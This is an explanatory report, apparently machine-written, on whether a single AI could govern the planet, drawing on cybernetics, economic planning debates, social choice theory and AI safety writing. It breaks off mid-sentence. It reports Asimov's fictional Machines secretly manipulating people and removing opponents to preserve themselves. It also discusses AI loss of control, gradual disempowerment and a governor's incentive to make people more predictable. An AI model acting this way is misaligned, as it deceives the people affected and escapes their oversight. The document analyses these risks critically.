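# Whether a single AI could govern the planet in the interests of its people

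## What it would mean for one AI to govern a planet

An AI governor would be a single artificial intelligence system with final say over the public affairs of the whole human population. It would set taxes, divide water between regions and decide who gets a scarce medicine first, and no parliament, court or army could overrule it. Nobody has built such a system, but the literature on the idea starts with a newspaper review in 1948 and continues through science fiction and philosophy to current research on AI safety.

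The main dispute in that literature is whether such a ruler could serve the people under it. It might lack the knowledge to do so, or it might pursue something other than their good. It might even do better, by its own measure, by changing what people believe and want than by meeting their needs. The evidence includes proofs about simplified models and measurements of present AI systems, but a good deal of it is analogy with human rulers and bureaucracies, which is weaker support.

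### One decision, from start to finish

A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. Engineers call this a feedback loop, and an AI governor would be a very large one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides such loops into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat until the system reaches its goal. An AI governor would observe the population, decide what to do by predicting the results of each action it could take and comparing them with its objective, act, and then observe again. The objective is whatever its builders designed or trained it to bring about, usually a quantity to maximize.

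In an invented example, a river supplies farms upstream and a city downstream during a dry summer. From river gauges, satellite images and household meters, the AI estimates that 100 units of water will be available this month. The farms want 80 and the city wants 40. The AI forecasts the results of several splits. If the farms get 80, they bring in a full harvest, but the city has to ration. If they get 60, they lose a tenth of the crop and the city gets its full 40. The AI needs an objective to choose between these outcomes. If its builders told it to maximise the value of output, it sends the water wherever it earns most, but if they told it to keep every household supplied, it gives the city its 40. It opens the sluices and measures again a month later. By then, farmers have drilled wells to replace the water they lost, so the groundwater is falling, and the AI accounts for this in its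 next calculation.

How much the wells matter depends on the optimisation horizon, meaning how far ahead the system counts the consequences of its actions. Over one season the wells supply water with no apparent downside, but over thirty years they may empty the aquifer. Unlike a room with a thermostat, farmers change their behaviour in response to a water policy, so the governor has to predict and steer their responses too.

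If the system learns from experience, its builders also need a reward, a score for its actions that training pushes it to increase. They might give it one point for every household that reports no water shortage. The builders want households to have water, but the score measures only what households report.

An AI could take part in the river decision in three roles. As an adviser, it would supply forecasts, and a commission of human officials would choose the split. As an administrator under human law, it would run the sluices hour by hour, but a legislature could amend the statute it worked under and a court could void its orders. As the final authority, it would choose both the split and its purpose, and nobody could reverse either choice. Only an AI in this last role is a governor, and this report is about whether such an AI would be fit to rule.

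An adviser, an administrator and a governor differ in who sets their goals. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they distinguish whoever sets the goals from the system used to reach them. An adviser or administrator remains an instrument of people who can change its instructions, however much of the work it does, while a governor has no such people above it. This is a better test than skill, because an administrator might be far cleverer than a governor.

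A system could drift from one role to another without anybody voting on it. Suppose the river commission has accepted the recommended split for twenty years. It may no longer employ anyone who could work out a different one, and a commissioner who departs from the forecast will be blamed if the crop fails. A legislature can lose control in much the same way. It keeps the power to amend the water statute, but if the administrator drafts every amendment and forecasts its cost, members can do little except approve. Chin and colleagues discuss a broader version of this worry, due to Kulveit and others, in which ordinary incentives pull the economy, the culture and the state away from human preferences until people can no longer influence outcomes. This would not require an AI to seize power, and Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control through AI far below superhuman ability. These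 are arguments about mechanisms, and no country has gone through the whole process, but they mean that a ban on AI governors would not by itself prevent an AI from coming to govern.

### A machine for governing

The idea is about as old as the computer. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December *Le Monde* carried a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian, under a headline about a "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that what was probably the world's first working computer, a prototype in Manchester, had run only that June. Triclot adds that Wiener took his title from the Greek word for a ship's pilot, unaware that the physicist Ampère had already used the term in 1834 for the science of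 government.

Dubarle's French text starts with three modest devices: a predictor that aims anti-aircraft guns, a machine to run a postal-cheque office, and a chess player. Each collects data, works through a set problem and, where needed, carries out the solution. Dubarle then asks whether one could build a machine to cover every political decision, either in a world of many states or under a "gouvernement unique de la planète" (a single government of the planet). The second case seemed to him much simpler. Wiener later quoted the passage in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in an English version that has "human government" here and so loses the word "single". Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group hostile to digital surveillance, reprinted the full French text in *Règne machinal* (2021).

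According to Dubarle, such a machine would not need police. He borrowed from game theory, in which the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed how players should act when each one's result depends on what the others do. The state would be the best-informed player in every game and the only one coordinating all the games, so everyone else would have to cooperate with its plan or face rapid ruin.

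Apart from the volume of data, the obstacle was that people react to results and so keep changing the rules of the game, as Gallup's pollsters had just discovered in the election that returned President Truman. Dubarle saw only two conditions under which prediction could become stable. Either most players are unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, perhaps with some arrangement to keep them unaware, or people have enough goodwill to hand the game over to a few privileged leaders. The first condition implies that a governor that needs accurate forecasts benefits when people do not understand what it is doing. Dubarle presented the two conditions as a hard lesson of mathematics, but he gave no derivation, and they read better as a conjecture, though a striking one for 1948.

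Wiener accepted the warning but thought the danger lay with people, because the machine itself was far too crude to take control of humanity. He feared that a person or group would use it to tighten their hold on everyone else, or that politicians would come to govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He wrote that something similar was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, through game theory and the officials who applied it. When he called the machine too crude, he was judging the machines of the 1950s, and he hedged with "so far" and "yet". His point about the users does not depend on the hardware, since whoever writes the objective of a governing machine has a large share in the governing.

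Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He illustrated the risk with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money without ruling out harm to his family, and gets it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener argued that a machine that cannot learn will be just as literal, while one that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle and need not decide as its owners would have. Researchers now use the term "misalignment" for a difference between the objective a system pursues and the one its makers intended.

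In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) imagined a governing machine that works. The book's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", is set in 2052, when supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy and have ended famine, waste and unemployment (Deseret News, 2026). The Machines are formally only advisers, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, observes that they have no way to enforce their instructions. But small problems have begun to appear, including overproduction at World Steel, a two-month delay to a canal in Mexico and trouble at a mercury company in Almadén. Byerley suspects that a group of industrialists, the Society for Humanity, is ignoring the Machines to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the society.

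The robot expert Susan Calvin tells Byerley not to bother, because the Machines use every act of disobedience as data for the next problem. To illustrate Asimov's mechanism with made-up figures, if a manager always makes a tenth less steel than the Machine specifies, and the right amount is 900 tonnes, the Machine will specify 1,000. Its advice then has the force of an order, even though anyone is free to reject it. Calvin says the recent errors are also deliberate. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and losing the Machines would harm humanity, so they are gently easing their opponents out of positions of influence. When Byerley had asked what caused the errors, the Machine had replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that an explanation exists and that people would be unhappier for knowing it.

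The inflated steel order is a clear case of manipulation, which means changing what people believe or want in ways that bypass their judgement or that they would reject if they understood them. The manager believes the plan calls for 1,000 tonnes, and the trick stops working once he learns how the figure came about.

Calvin goes further and suggests that humanity might be better off in a pastoral society with fewer people, in a caste society, or with no government at all. People used to industrial life would fight the change, she says, so the Machines had better make it without telling them. Her argument depends on the difference between preferences, which are what people want or choose, and interests, which are what is good for them. Although Byerley's contemporaries prefer industrial life, on her hypothesis they might be better off farming. Preferences and interests do differ in ordinary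 life, but Calvin has no independent evidence about where humanity's interests lie, and she admits that her account of the Machines is a guess. Asimov gives her the last word, but Byerley cannot check her account, because a faulty Machine and a benevolent one would both leave him with surplus steel and a refusal to explain.

### Singletons and nannies

Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) offered a more general concept in *What is a Singleton?* A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability), or even a moral code that everyone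 found it worthwhile to obey and enforce. An AI governor that could defeat all rivals would therefore be one kind of singleton.

Bostrom also suggests that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, unlike a giant ministry. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as physical security, and leave people to run everything else. An AI governor could interfere just as little and still govern, because its defining feature is having the final say. People under such a governor might forget it was there until they tried to do something it would not allow.

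The most concrete specification is in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011). He proposes a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge force of robots. Its fixed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and blocking any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against rewriting those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel expects a "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, and wants to delay it so that people have time to work out how to make it go well. In a follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a version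 that would hold the Singularity off for ever.

Goertzel would require the Nanny to avoid actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and to stay open to suggestions that it has misread its goals. But the Nanny itself would predict what the majority would think and decide whether a critic is right. Goertzel concedes that it might misread the instruction to be open-minded along with everything else. He replies only "Oops" to the possibility that someone discovers a fatal flaw after the Nanny is running, when nobody can undo the mistake.

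Goertzel's case depends heavily on the premise that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute this, holding that programming a safe Nanny means solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel can partly answer them, because a system that keeps its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself is harder to build than one that stays as it is. But somebody has to write down the right goals in either case, and Goertzel himself calls that a tough problem without a perfect solution. Muehlhauser and Salamon have the stronger argument on that point, and an error in the goals of a system with that much power could last two centuries.

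### The case for a single authority

Proposals like Goertzel's persist because the present system has a serious defect. No authority can bind all of its roughly two hundred sovereign states at once. Suppose there are a hundred countries of equal size, and each can cut its emissions at a cost of 10. Each cut prevents 100 in climate damage worldwide, or 1 per country. A country that cuts pays 10 and gets back 1, whatever the others do, so none of them cuts. The countries need not be stupid or wicked for this to happen. If an authority could make all hundred cut, each would pay 10 and avoid 100 in damage, leaving it 90 better off.

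Arms races have a similar structure, and Bostrom notes that they waste resources even when no war follows. His list of problems that may be insoluble without a singleton also includes a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared, and a lasting seizure of power by whichever state or clique first obtains a decisive technology. Voluntary restraint is a poor substitute for a singleton. Goertzel argues that if the United States stopped developing AI and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely take advantage of the opportunity rather than stop too.

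Bostrom has since put the argument in a stronger form, the vulnerable world hypothesis. He suggests that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes almost certain by default. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of half the world's output for over a decade. If a small group could cheaply make a weapon of that power, deterrence and ordinary policing would not be enough, because they let some offenders through and a single attack would be devastating. The world could become safe only with far greater capacities for preventive policing and global governance. Such technologies may not exist, but anyone who gives the hypothesis even a modest probability has a reason to take a single authority seriously.

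Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, extends the argument to government by an AI. Technologies with both peaceful and violent uses are giving private groups unprecedented destructive power. Some scholars propose that states respond with mass surveillance, which would take away some liberty. But the same spread of power weakens the state's ability to enforce its laws, so people might give up that liberty and still not be safe. Torres concludes that the only solution that currently looks plausible is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract. Torres recognizes that this depends largely on the superintelligence being friendly, and the chapter ultimately argues for giving priority to research on keeping such a machine beneficial.

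A machine might also be free of human partiality, since it has no relatives to appoint, no home province to favour and no election to win. It could see an eighty-year climate policy through without leaving it to a successor with other ideas. Goertzel responds to the worry that it would become a tyrant by arguing that "power corrupts" is an observation about human psychology, not a law about intelligent systems in general. The people who build the machine may still be partial, however. Goertzel considers whether they would install a secret override for themselves, and jokes darkly that rivals who suspected one would probably torture them for the password. His more practical suggestion is to develop the machine through an open, international and democratic process.

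In its strongest form, the argument is that some dangers require an authority that can bind everyone, and that a well-made AI could exercise that authority more evenly and for longer than any human institution. The first claim is better supported, but it does not by itself show that the authority must be an AI or must govern everything. A treaty organisation with real power to inspect weapons and emissions and enforce limits on them would fix the failure in the example above and leave water, schools and medicine to local governments.

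A human institution with narrower authority would also put less at stake on one institution. When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, Bostrom points out, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to places that do better. None of those remedies works under a bad singleton, because there is no society outside it. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within its borders as insurance. Preferring an AI with general authority to a narrower human institution requires believing that the AI would govern much better, and that belief depends first on how much it could know about the people it governed.

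## Whether one system could know enough to govern everyone

An AI governor in charge of a river has to cope with droughts, burst mains and farmers who drill wells. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, worked out a minimum that any controller must meet to cope with such things, whatever its builders make it from. He used the word "variety" for the number of distinct states a system can be in, or the number of distinct responses it can make. By his law of requisite variety, a regulator can keep results steady only if it has enough different responses to set against the different things that can go wrong:

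number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The formula holds when different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. Suppose a river reaches a dam at any of ten levels, from 0 to 9 units above normal, and the dam can hold back 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. Ten divided by four is 2.5, so at least three different levels must remain downstream. An operator can achieve three by bringing a river at 0 to 3 down to 0, a river at 4 to 7 down to 4, and a river at 8 or 9 down to 8. She cannot do better, because she must use at least one of the four settings for three or more river levels, and each of those levels gives a different result.

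Engineers often express the law in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one possibility. The river has about 3.3 bits of variety and the dam has 2, which leaves about 1.3 bits uncontrolled. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects this subtraction to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. A governor's orders also have to travel through channels of limited capacity, so a clever central plan achieves little if the sluices have only four settings.

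Ashby's law does not rule out governing a planet. It concerns how many outcomes are possible, not how much each one matters, and a town may not care whether the river stands at 0 or 4 as long as it never reaches 8. Ashby also allowed for what he called the very large system, which Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes as too big to specify fully, and which somebody must regulate without ever wholly knowing it. But every difference that matters needs a response somewhere. The response need not come from the centre, since a farmer who opens her own gate when her field is dry is also a regulator.

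### What a regulator has to model

A controller also has to know when to use each response. Conant and Ashby published a theorem about this in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System" (1970). In their set-up, the system is in one of a finite number of states, the regulator picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes outcomes as uniform as possible. Suppose the dam operator sometimes holds back 2 units and sometimes 3 at the same river level. She could make the results more uniform by always choosing the setting that gives the more common result. The best regulator therefore produces one outcome for each state, and the simplest of the best regulators makes one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call that fixed matching of responses to states a model.

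"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves much less than its title suggests. A table matching ten river levels to ten dam settings would count as a model, though nobody could use it to forecast next week's level. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's actual state, while an AI governor would see its population only through meters, forms and reports. And success in the theorem means keeping the outcome constant, even if that outcome is a town flooded to the same depth every day.

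Conant and Ashby inferred from their proof that a living brain must form models of its environment to regulate well for survival. This is plausible, but mainly for reasons outside the proof. An animal sees only part of its surroundings and has to act before the consequences arrive. A governor would be in the same position, so it would need a model that could forecast, mostly how people would behave.

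### Prices, planners and computers

Economists had spent decades arguing about whether a central body could have such a model of an economy. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner could not even compare two ways of making the same thing. A power line, for example, could use either copper or aluminium. An engineer can work out how many tonnes of each the job would take, but she cannot tell from that which is the better use of a country's metal. A private firm can compare the two prices, which reflect what other users would pay. If the state owns all the copper and aluminium, nobody trades them, so they have no prices.

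The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up. Friedrich Hayek answered in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the board would not have the data, because much of the knowledge that matters is about particular times and places, such as which lorry is half empty or which warehouse has surplus stock. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone collecting them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them know about the mine.

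Lange returned to the subject in "The Computer and the Market" (1967), calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*). He expected an electronic computer to solve the same equations in under a second.

Lange saw the market as a way of solving equations whose terms already exist. If he was right, a fast enough machine could replace it. Hayek argued that people discover what they can make, and what they would give up for it, only when they have to choose. In that case, much of the data a planner needs does not exist until people choose, and a planner who chose for them would not have it.

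### The thousand-year plan

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), estimates how much work Lange's computer would have to do. It starts from linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable mix of outputs that the available resources allow, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent. With the best guaranteed methods Shalizi knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities the planner has to choose. A problem with a thousand times as many quantities therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

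The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer can solve a problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the planner has to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With a thousand locations, the planner has to choose 12 billion quantities. Computing time grows much faster than the number of goods, so a single plan would take roughly a thousand years.

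Faster computers would eventually answer this objection. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi wrote that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle" and estimated that 35 doublings of computing speed, about half a century at the historical pace, would cancel the factor of 30 billion. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. If the number of steps grew as n^2.5, the thousand years would shrink to one. But a planet has far more than a thousand locations. With a million, the factor becomes 10^21, which takes about 70 doublings to cancel.

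Faster computing helps much less with goods that have large fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, a runway and a minimum of fuel however few people are on board, so a planner cannot schedule half a flight at half the cost. Shalizi points out that no general-purpose method solves problems of this kind well, and such costs occur throughout a modern economy.

Shalizi also raises two problems unrelated to speed. First, someone has to decide how many bed sheets a lab coat is worth before the calculation starts, and the computer then treats that decision as given. Second, people lie to planners about what they have and can produce, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical way to deal with this. A governor with cameras in every warehouse could catch lies about stocks, but the cameras would not show how much a factory could make if its workers tried harder. Workers have a strong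 reason to understate that amount if it will set next year's quota.

Shalizi also considers breaking the plan into many small problems and giving each to its own processor. The processors would have to take some account of one another, for instance through prices, and each would then look much like a firm. An AI governor built this way might legally be one system but work as a market. An AI governor could also plan much less of the economy. Shalizi observes that central banks are planning bodies too, and they set only a few prices. His estimate is therefore a strong objection to a governor that plans the production of every coat, but it is hardly an objection to one that sets a carbon tax.

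### Copying what the café manager knows

Computing power alone does not meet Hayek's objection, because a planner cannot process local knowledge it never receives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is also making this knowledge easier to collect. Machine learning can use recordings and records of people's work to extract tacit knowledge, meaning skills they use but cannot explain. It can also find patterns that no person could spot. Once that knowledge is in a database or a trained model, a head office can copy it at almost no cost.

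The argument rests on a model of a company with a head office and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. A manager puts effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, and her café is worth nothing to anyone who lacks that knowledge. If head office cannot copy what she knows, the chain does best when she owns the café. She would then keep the benefit of her effort even if she fell out with head office, so she has more reason to learn. If head office can copy her knowledge, it can own both the knowledge and the café, and coordinate her café with the others.

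Whether it should depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the share of that value she could get on her own. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. With N managers, of whom head office can keep track of only K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

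Suppose a chain has a hundred cafés, and each manager could get a fifth of the value alone. If head office can keep track of only ten cafés, coordination must multiply the value of effort about twelvefold before the formula guarantees that centralising is worthwhile, compared with a gain of 21 per cent if it can keep track of all hundred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to greatly increase this capacity, K.

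They also point to companies that centralised long before current AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each store stocked. These cases show that a head office can take over decisions that once needed someone on the spot. But Mrs. Fields bought its flour at market prices and its customers could buy their biscuits elsewhere, so the company always had outside evidence of whether its plan worked. An AI that governed everything would have to produce that evidence itself.

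Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard to copy, especially knowledge of rare situations that leave little data, but they expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that copying works in both directions. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains, and a café owner whose AI could supply that knowledge might not need the franchise. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of the firm supports conclusions about command economies. His objection shows that where decisions are made depends on who has access to the technology. It has less bearing on whether a governor would succeed once it existed, since such a governor could keep the best AI for itself.

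Hayek's defenders have two further replies. One is that productive knowledge is fleeting as well as tacit and local, as the AI company Thinking Machines describes it in a *Wall Street Journal* passage reproduced in DBx (2026). Copying a fact is useless if it is out of date by the time it arrives. That is a real constraint, but faster networks ease it.

The second reply, from an essay by the Cosmos Institute, is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk. In 1979 Akio Morita, the co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman although the company's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The institute argues that more data about what customers said they wanted would not have helped, because the product itself partly created the demand. It is less convincing when it argues that no machine could match a bank manager's sense that a borrower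 is hiding something. It admits that people once said much the same about driving, and it gives little support for its claim that social judgement is different in kind.

The Walkman argument holds even if machines become excellent judges of borrowers. A governor could experiment by launching a hundred unusual products in a hundred towns and seeing what sold. It would then need people to be free to refuse the products, and preferably free to try ideas that it considered hopeless, as Morita's colleagues considered his. That would mean leaving much of the economy ungoverned in order to learn from it.

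An AI that governed by making everyone's decisions well could also damage the supply of knowledge it relies on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which people who work out what to do in their own circumstances also add a little to what everybody knows. AI recommendations replace some of that effort, so people learn less and contribute less. In the worst case, useful general knowledge gradually disappears, which the MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) calls "knowledge collapse". This result comes from a model, and nobody has observed such a collapse. But the effect would be especially strong among farmers who no longer choose their crops and so stop noticing which ones suit the soil.

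### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A governor's forecasts would also affect the people they described. Dubarle noticed this problem in 1948, and "Performative Prediction" (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, formalized it. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that makes the fewest errors on a fixed population. In the paper, the population changes depending on which model is deployed, because people react to it. A model is "performatively stable" if it makes the fewest errors on the population that results from deploying it.

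Suppose a governor publishes a forecast of how many cars will use a bridge, and some drivers stay away when the forecast is high, so that the number who come is 800 minus half the forecast. If the governor forecasts 800, only 400 come. If it then forecasts 400, 600 come. The next two rounds bring 500 and 550, and the numbers approach 533, where the forecast is correct. Now suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so that the number is 800 minus one and a half times the forecast. A forecast of 400 brings 200 cars, a forecast of 200 brings 500, and a forecast of 500 brings 50. Each correction makes the next error bigger. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, that repeated retraining converges if people's reactions are weak enough relative to how sharply the error measure penalises mistakes.

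Forecasting is still possible when people react to the forecast. A governor that knew exactly how the second group of drivers behaved could announce 320 straight away and be right. But it would need to know how people react as well as what the traffic is, and it could learn how they react to a new policy only by trying the policy or by guessing from old ones.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, think that this defeats any system that tries to optimise a society on its own. They call a system "solipsistic" if it is built on the assumption that the world will carry on as before once the system starts acting in it. In one of their scenarios, competing AI booking systems learn to make fake restaurant reservations, the restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and people go hungry while the restaurants are half empty. They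 call such optimisation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason it gives others to abandon the pattern.

They give three reasons why even a better system would fail to predict people's reactions. First, nobody has data on how people behave under such a powerful AI, because none has ever existed. Second, people who know that a system is predicting them may act differently. Third, there are far too many possible combinations of behaviour to model in full, so a system has to simplify, usually by treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. The bridge example shows that the second reason is not decisive when people react in regular ways. It is stronger when people gain by being unpredictable, as tax evaders do. The first reason is the hardest to overcome, because the missing data would appear only after the AI had taken power.

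*Solipsistic Superintelligence* is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns many systems with nobody in charge, such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating. Trivedi and colleagues do consider the view that one well-aligned system would be safer than many poorly understood ones. They answer that people would still adapt to the single system, and that there would be no backup if it were subtly wrong. That seems right, but a sole ruler could also forbid some of the ways people adapt, such as phantom bookings, which a booking system can't do. If farmers reacted to a water policy by drilling wells, the ruler could improve its forecast of the drilling or cap the wells.

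### Making people easier to predict

Under Ashby's formula, the dam operator can reduce the number of levels downstream either by adding settings to the dam or by changing something upstream so that the river arrives at fewer levels. A governor with too little variety has the same choice. It can build a larger model, with more sensors and more finely tailored responses, or it can make people more alike. A crude model is enough if every farm on the river grows the same wheat and irrigates on the same day.

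Once an AI governor's forecasts affect people's behaviour, it can reduce its errors either by learning more about people or by making them easier to forecast. A system that learns from its errors could arrive at the second method without anybody suggesting it. In the extreme case, it could close a bridge and correctly forecast zero cars every day. This is an influence incentive, meaning that the system scores higher if it changes the people it deals with, whether or not it intends to. A governor scored on satisfaction has a related incentive to make people easier to please.

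*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, describes how states made their societies "legible", meaning easy for a distant official to understand. They imposed permanent surnames to tax and conscript people, and replaced complicated local land rights with a register showing one owner per plot. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters who wanted a countable supply of timber replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single tree species. The first crop grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy but weren't recorded in their tables.

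Scott valued some of what legibility made possible, such as vaccination campaigns, and did not think it always ends in disaster. He blamed the worst cases, including Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers in the 1970s, on a combination of four things: administrative simplification, overconfidence in scientific design, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. An AI governor might not be overconfident or willing to use force. But nobody could overrule it, so its subjects would be unable to resist from the start, much as Scott's weak societies were.

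A single governor tends towards uniformity, but this would be unavoidable only if it could not enlarge its own capacity, tolerate more varied results or leave decisions to other people. None of these limits is inevitable. The officials Scott describes simplified partly because clerks and paper were expensive, whereas an AI could handle a thousand kinds of land tenure as easily as one. It could give every farm its own irrigation schedule, where a ministry would have set one date for the whole valley. Some uniformity is also harmless or useful, such as having everyone drive on the same side of the road.

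However, cheap computing does not remove the tendency to standardise. A governor that tailors its responses to each person has to observe each person closely, so avoiding standardisation may mean more surveillance. Standardising may also remain cheaper, and a system told to minimise cost or forecasting error will standardise wherever its objective gives no weight to people's differences. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which language models produce homogeneous outputs and shift human language towards their own patterns. Those studies concern wording, not ways of life, but they suggest that uniformity can grow without anyone ordering it.

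Delegation avoids both problems, because people who decide things for themselves supply variety that the governor would otherwise have to supply. But the governor also gives up control over the results, and it will do so only if its objective makes that loss worthwhile. The governor's builders would have to decide how much people's differences count and how to weigh one person's claims against another's.

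## Whose interests the governor would pursue, and how they would be added up

An AI told to pursue the interests of the population would have to weigh some people's interests against others'. In the river example, there is too little water for both the farms and the city, so the AI would have to decide how much wheat to give up to spare the city a month of rationing. Almost everything else a government does involves a similar conflict, so the AI needs a rule that turns many people's interests into one ranking of policies. Social choice theory is the study of such rules, and one of its oldest findings is that the most obvious one, majority voting, can fail to produce a ranking.

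### Three voters and one reservoir

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide whether a reservoir's spare water goes to farms, a city or a wetland. Ana ranks the farms first, the city second and the wetland third. Ben's order is city, wetland, farms, and Chloe's is wetland, farms, city. If they vote on two uses at a time, the farms beat the city, the city beats the wetland, and the wetland beats the farms, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

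The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this cycle in the eighteenth century. It lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the outcome, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. If the farms face the city first, for example, the wetland beats the winner. A governor that promised to follow the majority could therefore choose any of the three outcomes and truthfully report that the majority had voted for it.

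In the middle of the twentieth century the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule fully escapes such problems. He wanted a rule that always produces an ordering and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, "never a cycle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four further conditions:

- The rule must work for any coherent rankings that people might have.
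- If everyone prefers one option to another, the result must do so too.
- No single person's strict preferences may always decide the result.
- The order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, so that opinions about the wetland cannot affect whether the farms come ahead of the city.

With at least two people and three options, no rule meets all of these conditions.

Groups can still decide some questions coherently. The first condition requires a rule to handle every possible pattern of opinion, but some patterns cause no trouble. If the only question is how much water to hold back, and everyone likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. The economist Duncan Black proved this for such preferences, which are called "single-peaked". Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no way of lining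 up the three options in Condorcet's cycle makes all three voters' preferences single-peaked. But a governor would often face choices like the one between farms, city and wetland, where the options do not lie along a line.

The last condition is also open to question, because a rule based only on how people rank two options leaves out how much they care. Ana may hardly care whether the farms or the city get the water, while Chloe may lose her livelihood if the city gets it. A governor with this information would have a good reason to use it.

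### Adding up gains and losses

Suppose policy A gives 60 people a gain of 1 each and another 40 people a loss of 10 each, while policy B leaves everyone as they are. In a vote, A wins by 60 to 40. But A's total is 60 − 400 = −340, compared with 0 for B. If a gain of 1 is a slightly shorter commute and a loss of 10 is losing a home, most people would think the total gives a better answer than the vote.

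The best-known argument for using totals is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It relies on utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome, which economists work out from the gambles she would accept. For example, if a farmer is indifferent between 60 units of water for certain and a coin toss for either 80 or 30, then her utility for 60 units is halfway between her utilities for 80 and 30.

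Harsanyi assumed that every person chooses among gambles consistently in this way, and that whoever decides for society does so too. He also assumed that society prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who discuss the theorem in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that it requires everyone to hold the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Given all this, society's utility for an outcome x must have the form:

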